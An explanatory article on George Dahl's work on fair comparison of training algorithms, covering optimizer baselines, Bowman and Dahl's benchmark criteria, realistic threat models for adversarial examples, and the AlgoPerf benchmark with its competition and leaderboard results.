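The first test was to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, to 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet within 2,512 steps at a batch size of 32,768. LARS reached the target in 35 of 50 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34, and both had a median accuracy of 75.97%. The second test was to train BERT, a language model. LAMB's developers had said that Adam could not train BERT as well as LAMB could at batch sizes this large. With tuned Adam and a batch size of 32,768, BERT scored 91.58 on a reading-comprehension test, compared with the 91.48 reported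 for LAMB. Faults in the public BERT code probably caused part of the earlier gap, because the code left out a standard correction from Adam and made the learning rate jump at one point in training.

The ImageNet result depended on details as small as how the learning rate rose at the start of training. LARS worked best with a straight-line increase and Nesterov momentum with a curved one. When the team swapped these schedules without tuning anything else, accuracy fell to 75.69% for LARS and 75.79% for Nesterov momentum, both below the target. An experimenter could therefore have made either optimizer look better by giving both the schedule that suited that optimizer.

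Nado and colleagues did not claim that the older optimizers were better. To match LARS, they had run repeated tuning searches and copied tricks from its published code, and they acknowledged that more tuning could improve the results for LARS or the older optimizers. With a looser limit of 6,000 steps, several optimizers passed the target with little tuning. They concluded that researchers should stop relying on baselines they tune themselves and compete on a shared benchmark with partly hidden workloads. A working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium, had already started work in this direction and later produced AlgoPerf.

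### Four criteria for language benchmarks

Dahl and Samuel Bowman of New York University made a similar case about tests of language understanding. By 2021, models had approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a leading benchmark, and on much of its harder successor, but they still failed simple questions testing the skills the benchmarks were meant to measure. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) proposed four criteria for a good benchmark.

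- **Validity.** A higher score should mean that a system is better at the task. The test needs to cover the full range of language in its subject area, and it should contain no accidental clues that let a system find the answer without understanding the text.
- **Reliable labels.** The answers should be correct and the questions clear. Bowman and Dahl asked whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich", on which reasonable people differ. A model can learn which answer most annotators give and so outscore any one of them, which looks like superhuman understanding.
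- **Statistical power.** The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between systems that matters.
- **Disincentives for biased models.** A benchmark should not reward harmful social stereotypes. Since no single test can rule them out, Bowman and Dahl suggested separate bias tests alongside the main score. One benchmark already required such a test, but most papers left out the result.

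The criteria are hard to meet. The two researchers knew of no simple check for validity, and they estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million even under optimistic assumptions.

### Tests built from a model's failures

Bowman and Dahl were responding partly to the popular alternative of building tests from examples that a current model gets wrong. For example, Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench in 2021, a platform where people try to write examples that fool a model.

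Bowman and Dahl worried that testing models only on questions that an existing model got wrong rewards developers for making models "different without being better". Suppose models A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, with no overlap. Both score 90%, but if a researcher keeps only the questions A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, even though B is no better. This filtering also removes the questions that test what A already does well, so nobody would notice if a new model had lost those skills. Bowman and Dahl wanted ordinary test sets for regular use and thought occasional adversarial competitions could supplement them.

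The case for Dynabench is that fixed tests stop being useful too quickly. Kiela and colleagues pointed out that models once took decades to pass human scores on a benchmark and now take only a few years. Dynabench collects new examples over several rounds against the best current models, and the examples can also serve as training data. Repeated rounds partly address the objection, because a later round against B would expose B's mistakes. But a score still depends on which model the question writers were trying to fool, so Dynabench seems better suited to finding weaknesses than to ranking systems.

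### How much data does a small improvement need?

Bowman and Dahl illustrated statistical power by comparing a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% with a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Each removes one error in twenty, since the error rate falls from 20% to 19% in the first case and from 2% to 1.9% in the second. They wrote that detecting the second improvement needs "two orders of magnitude" more data than detecting the first, or about 100 times as much.

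A standard approximation gives a smaller figure. If p is the accuracy and d the difference to detect, the number of test examples n follows

n ∝ p(1 − p) / d²

For the first rise this is 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.01² = 1,600, and for the second it is 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.001² = 19,600, about 12 times as large. The tenfold smaller difference multiplies the requirement by 100, but scores near 98% vary less by chance than scores near 80%, which reduces it by a factor of about eight. The requirement would be 100 times as large only if the random variation stayed the same.

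That assumption can make sense when both models answer the same questions. Only questions that exactly one model gets right help to separate them, so the random variation depends on how common those questions are. Bowman and Dahl wrote that a few thousand examples would be enough for the first rise. That fits two models that differ in this way on about 3% of questions, which would need roughly 2,400 examples at the usual statistical thresholds. If they still differ on 3% when both are near 98%, the second rise needs about 240,000, or 100 times as many, but the two models would then have to make mostly different mistakes. If their disagreements shrink in proportion to their errors, the second rise needs only 10 times as many. Bowman and Dahl cited an earlier study by Dallas Card and colleagues for their figure without stating its assumptions, so it is best read as a pessimistic estimate, though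 even a tenfold increase would be costly.

By 2025 and 2026, developers usually tested general-purpose models without first training them on examples from the benchmark, so Bowman and Dahl's preference for training and test data from the same source mattered less. Their concerns about labels and statistical power still applied. Errors in the answer key become important when models score near the top, and a one-point lead on a 500-question test is a difference of five answers. Validity had become harder to protect because test questions can leak into the web text models train on. This strengthens the case for writing new questions, as Dynabench does, but these need not be ones that a particular model gets wrong. The bias criterion seems to have had the least effect on the headline scores that developers compare.

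### Realistic rules for attackers

Dahl had earlier called for more realistic evaluation in security research. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model fail. In more than fifty papers on defenses against such inputs, the attacker received a random image and could change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Dahl, could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker had to make changes too small for people to notice.

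Spammers write their messages from scratch, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing can crop the picture because their viewers don't mind. Researchers in the field often described an attacker who makes subtle changes to a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign over instead.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will make an ordinary mistake. Many defenses increased the number of ordinary mistakes, which made this attack easier. The team then tested the leading defense for images of handwritten digits. It had held up against small changes, but it failed every time they altered the background and left the digit readable. They recommended that anyone who claims a security benefit describe at least one real system and what its attackers can do.

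Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that a model's error rate on ordinary test data is an inadequate measure of security, because attackers look for mistakes that are easy to find and repeat. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that might help security later.

Dahl has made no known public statement on the risks of AI beyond the concerns about security and social bias in these papers.

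## AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms

Dahl founded and chaired the MLCommons working group that built the shared benchmark he and Nado had called for in 2021. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023), a paper with 25 authors, set out the problem and the rules. By then researchers had published well over a hundred training methods, most of them within seven years, and most practitioners never used them.

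### Why comparisons disagree

Two training runs can alternate several times in which has the lower error, so which run is faster depends on the target error rate. In one example, two runs of Adam on ResNet-50 ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%, but the run that ended at 24.4% had the lower error for much of training.

Small changes to the network can also change which algorithm has the lower error. On an image network called Wide ResNet, Nesterov momentum had an error of 3.76% and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, had 4.07%. Dahl and colleagues then changed how far the filters move across the image in the network's last block. Nesterov momentum's error rose to 7.26% and AdamW's to 4.20%. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps brought Nesterov momentum's error back down to 3.78%.

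The third difficulty is tuning, which papers rarely describe in full. The team gave AdamW two ranges of settings to search, one inside the other. With 20 tries, the narrower range gave better results on all eight workloads. On ResNet-50, its typical error was 23.3%, compared with 24.3% for the wider range. Both ranges looked reasonable beforehand, so a researcher could unintentionally make a competing algorithm look worse by choosing the wider one.

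Even the goal of tuning can distort a comparison between training methods. ResNet-50 reached nearly the same error whether the learning rate fell to zero over 186,666 steps or 233,333. Someone tuning only for the lowest error has no reason to look for the shorter run. If another researcher then uses the longer run as the baseline for a new method, the older method appears to need 25% more steps than it does.

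### The rules

An AlgoPerf entry consists of four pieces of code, which update the weights, set up the algorithm's stored state, choose the next training examples and set the batch size. The organizers supply everything else, including the network and the timing code, so a faster time cannot come from a better network. Within an entry, only the batch size may differ between workloads.

All entries run on the same type of machine, which at first had eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors. The original eight workloads are two image classifiers, two speech recognizers, and one network each for predicting properties of molecules, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans and translating German into English.

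The working group set the target for each workload in advance by trying four standard optimizers with 200 settings each, rerunning the best combination 20 times and taking the median error on held-out data. An entry's result on a workload is the time it takes to reach the target, and it gets no credit for that workload if it runs out of time.

There are two rulesets:

- **Outside tuning.** Entrants supply a range or list of settings, the same for every workload. In the first competition the organizers tried five settings per workload and counted the fastest. They repeated this five times and took the median. The 2023 design had allowed 20 settings, but that cost too much.
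- **Self-tuning.** The algorithm gets no outside help, and any time it spends trying settings counts. Entries in the first competition had three times as long to finish.

To discourage entrants from tailoring their algorithms to the eight known workloads, the group also designed three altered versions of each, for example with a different type of normalization layer. The organizers picked among these at random after entries closed. An entry that failed an altered version lost its credit for the original.

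### From running times to a score

For each workload, the organizers divide an entry's time by the fastest time anyone achieved. Let ρ(τ) be the share of workloads on which the entry finished within τ times the fastest time. A graph of ρ is called a performance profile, and the score is its average height between 1 and 4:

score = ⅓ × ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ

If an entry takes 1, 1 and 1.5 times the fastest time on three workloads and fails the fourth, its profile is 0.5 from τ = 1 to 1.5 and 0.75 from τ = 1.5 to 4. Its score is then (0.5 × 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.75) / 3, or about 0.71.

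The score can also be calculated by giving each workload (4 − r)/3 points and averaging them, where r is the entry's time divided by the fastest entry's time. An entry that takes twice as long as the fastest loses a third of a point on that workload, while one that fails loses the whole point. The score therefore rewards reliability more than speed. It also depends on which other entries compete, so scores from different years or rulesets are not comparable.

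### The first competition

The competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Kasimbeg and colleagues' analysis lists results for 15 entries and two baselines, both of which used NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum).

| Ruleset | Entry | Score | Training time compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tuning | Distributed Shampoo | 0.78 | 28% less |
| Outside tuning | Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.71 | 27% less |
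| Outside tuning | Generalized Adam (Dahl and others) | 0.64 | 11% less |
| Outside tuning | Baseline | 0.57 | – |
| Self-tuning | Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.8542 | 8% less |
| Self-tuning | Baseline | 0.8194 | – |
| Self-tuning | NAdamW Sequential (Dahl, Medapati and others) | 0.3308 | 92% more |

The last column treats a failed run as if it had reached the target exactly at the deadline, which flatters entries that fail often.

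Distributed Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight workloads but reached the target on seven. Its lead over Schedule-Free AdamW depended on the molecule workload. Schedule-Free AdamW lost its credit there because a competitor trained the altered version about five times as fast, and the rules allow at most a fourfold gap. Without that workload, Schedule-Free AdamW would have won. Leaving out any other single workload would not have changed the winner in either ruleset.

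Generalized Adam was the only entry in either ruleset that reliably reached the ResNet-50 target. Dahl's self-tuning entry did much worse. It tried three fixed settings one after another, with the time for all of them counted, and on the advertising workload it took about four times as long as Schedule-Free AdamW.

Dahl and Schneider chaired the working group, so the competition rules allowed them to enter and be ranked but not to win prize money. Teams from Meta and its collaborators took first place in both rulesets. Mike Rabbat of Meta, a member of the Distributed Shampoo team, had influenced the rules and also co-wrote the analysis of the results. The shared code and fixed targets limit how much his overlapping roles could have affected the results.

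### How the two winners work

Because Adam treats each weight separately, it ignores how the gradients of different weights vary together. Tracking every pair would be impossible in practice, because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and therefore a trillion pairs. Shampoo approximates the pairs with two tables of a million numbers each, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. If G is the layer's gradient written as a matrix, the basic rule is

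L ← L + GGᵀ and R ← R + GᵀG

step = learning rate × L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Distributed Shampoo shortens the step in directions where gradients have been large and lengthens it where they have been small. It uses matrix roots, which are slow to compute, so it divides the work among the processors and reuses each result for many steps. Rohan Anil and colleagues described the distributed version in 2020, and the Meta team adapted it to PyTorch, a software library for neural networks.

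Schedule-Free AdamW deals with a different problem. Most training recipes lower the learning rate toward zero at the end, so the user has to decide in advance when the end will be. Aaron Defazio and colleagues replaced the falling learning rate with averaging. Their method keeps a fast-moving set of weights, z, and a running average of them, x. It computes the gradient at a point between the two:

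y = a × x + (1 − a) × z

The method uses that gradient to take an Adam-style step on z, then averages the new z into x. Averaging smooths out the random movement in z, much as a falling learning rate would, and x can serve as the finished network whenever the user stops training. The method still has a learning rate, but the self-tuning entry used the same value for every workload.

### Five tries, or none

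The outside-tuning rules leave open which five settings someone should try on a new problem. In *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) ran 200 settings of NAdamW on all eight workloads. Only two of the 200 reached the ResNet-50 target, and no workload had more than 24 that worked.

The team, which included Dahl, built a list by repeatedly adding whichever setting most improved the list's combined results. They built each list from seven workloads and tested it on the eighth. Five-setting lists reached the target on seven of the eight workloads, all except translation. Trying five learning rates with everything else fixed succeeded on two. Vizier, Google's automated tuning tool, also succeeded on two with five tries and on three with ten. On most workloads a list did as well as at least 15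 random tries, though it had no clear advantage on translation or advertising.

These results are strong for such a small budget, but the researchers already had some information about the eighth workload. They had chosen their search range to include the best settings from the earlier target-setting runs on all eight workloads.

Removing the tuning altogether is harder. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, examined seven methods that choose the learning rate themselves. Four of them start from a formula for the best constant learning rate:

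learning rate = D / (G√K)

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and K is the number of steps. Nobody knows D beforehand, so the methods estimate it during training. The formula holds for bowl-shaped loss functions, but the loss functions of deep networks don't have that shape.

With the default settings from their original papers, the "learning-rate-free" methods did poorly against AdamW and NAdamW, each of which also used a single setting for all eight workloads. The researchers then searched for settings that worked well across all the workloads. This greatly improved some of the methods, but the best still scored slightly below NAdamW tuned the same way. Users no longer had to set a learning rate, but they still had to choose the length of training, or an equivalent schedule, for each workload to get good results.

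### The leaderboard in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the working group moved from a one-time competition to a rolling leaderboard. It had already proposed several ways to reduce the computation the benchmark required. For example, because the altered workloads had made little difference to the 2024 rankings, the group suggested replacing them with one or two new workloads, such as a language model.

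*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports self-tuning results for a new version of AlgoPerf that adds a language model. This version has nine workloads and runs on machines with four of Nvidia's newer A100 processors. The ninth workload trains the language model on educational web pages, with a limit of about 13 hours. The 13 entries include some algorithms twice, once in PyTorch and once in JAX.

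| Entry | Overall rank | Score | Share of time limit used on the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 1 | 0.5679 | Missed target |
| AdEMAMix, set to act like AdamW (PyTorch) | 2 | 0.5191 | 38% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 0.4405 | 32% |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.4231 | 32% |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 12 | 0.2464 | 27% |

Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching the targets on six of the nine workloads. Khaled and Alice Yang, two of the paper's co-authors, also helped develop that method. The new version corrects how the old one handled batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales a network's internal values. The old version collected the batch normalization statistics at y, although the benchmark tests the network at x. The correction made ResNet-50 train stably, but no entry reached the ResNet-50 target.

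The runner-up used AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW. This entry phased in the second average over 500,000 steps, far longer than any workload lasted, so it was effectively AdamW. A carefully tuned version of AdamW, the standard method, therefore beat every new idea except the winner's.

Small differences in rank mean little. The same Schedule-Free algorithm came first in PyTorch and fifth in JAX, partly because the two libraries run the workloads at different speeds. When the researchers made every target 10% easier, the JAX version rose to first and the genuine AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth to second.

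The ranking of algorithms can depend on the ruleset. In a separate experiment, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 settings for each of four algorithms. When they picked the best setting for each workload, the fastest on average was Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across the different directions in a weight matrix. When they used a single setting for all nine workloads, Muon kept only 47% of its speed while NAdamW kept 65.5%, which made NAdamW slightly faster.

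### Do the results apply to large language models?

The main objection to AlgoPerf is that its networks train on one machine in about a day, while the largest language models need thousands of processors. Dahl and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the benchmark had no language modeling and only one size of machine. They believed the results would be relevant at other scales, but wrote that measuring at much larger and smaller ones would be better.

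The best evidence for the objection comes from *Fantastic pretraining optimizers and where to find them*, in which Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared optimizers for language models. Optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, as Shampoo and Muon do, trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but a model with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. If the trend continued, little of this advantage would remain in the largest models. Muon did best in shorter runs, but two related optimizers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it in longer ones.

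Other evidence is more favorable. A July 2026 study reports gains at several billion parameters, and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large language models, were trained with Muon. Those runs show that such an optimizer works at that size, but measuring how much time it saved would require an equally large run with well-tuned AdamW.

AlgoPerf's language-model results support a narrower form of the objection. The overall winner missed the target on that workload, while the twelfth-place entry tied for the fastest time. Someone who trains only language models would learn more from that workload's results than from the total score. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists every entry's time on every workload in the first competition, which allows the same kind of check.

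The working group has added a language model but has not tested whether speed-ups hold for larger models. Kasimbeg and colleagues point out weaknesses in one popular alternative, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its entrants can change the network along with the optimizer, and results from its short runs may be misleading about longer ones.

Dahl and colleagues had also argued for testing many kinds of network. Adam may do well on today's popular designs partly because researchers developed them while using Adam, so a language-only benchmark could miss an optimizer that makes a different kind of network practical. This is a good argument for variety, but it doesn't address scale, and AlgoPerf still uses only one size of machine.
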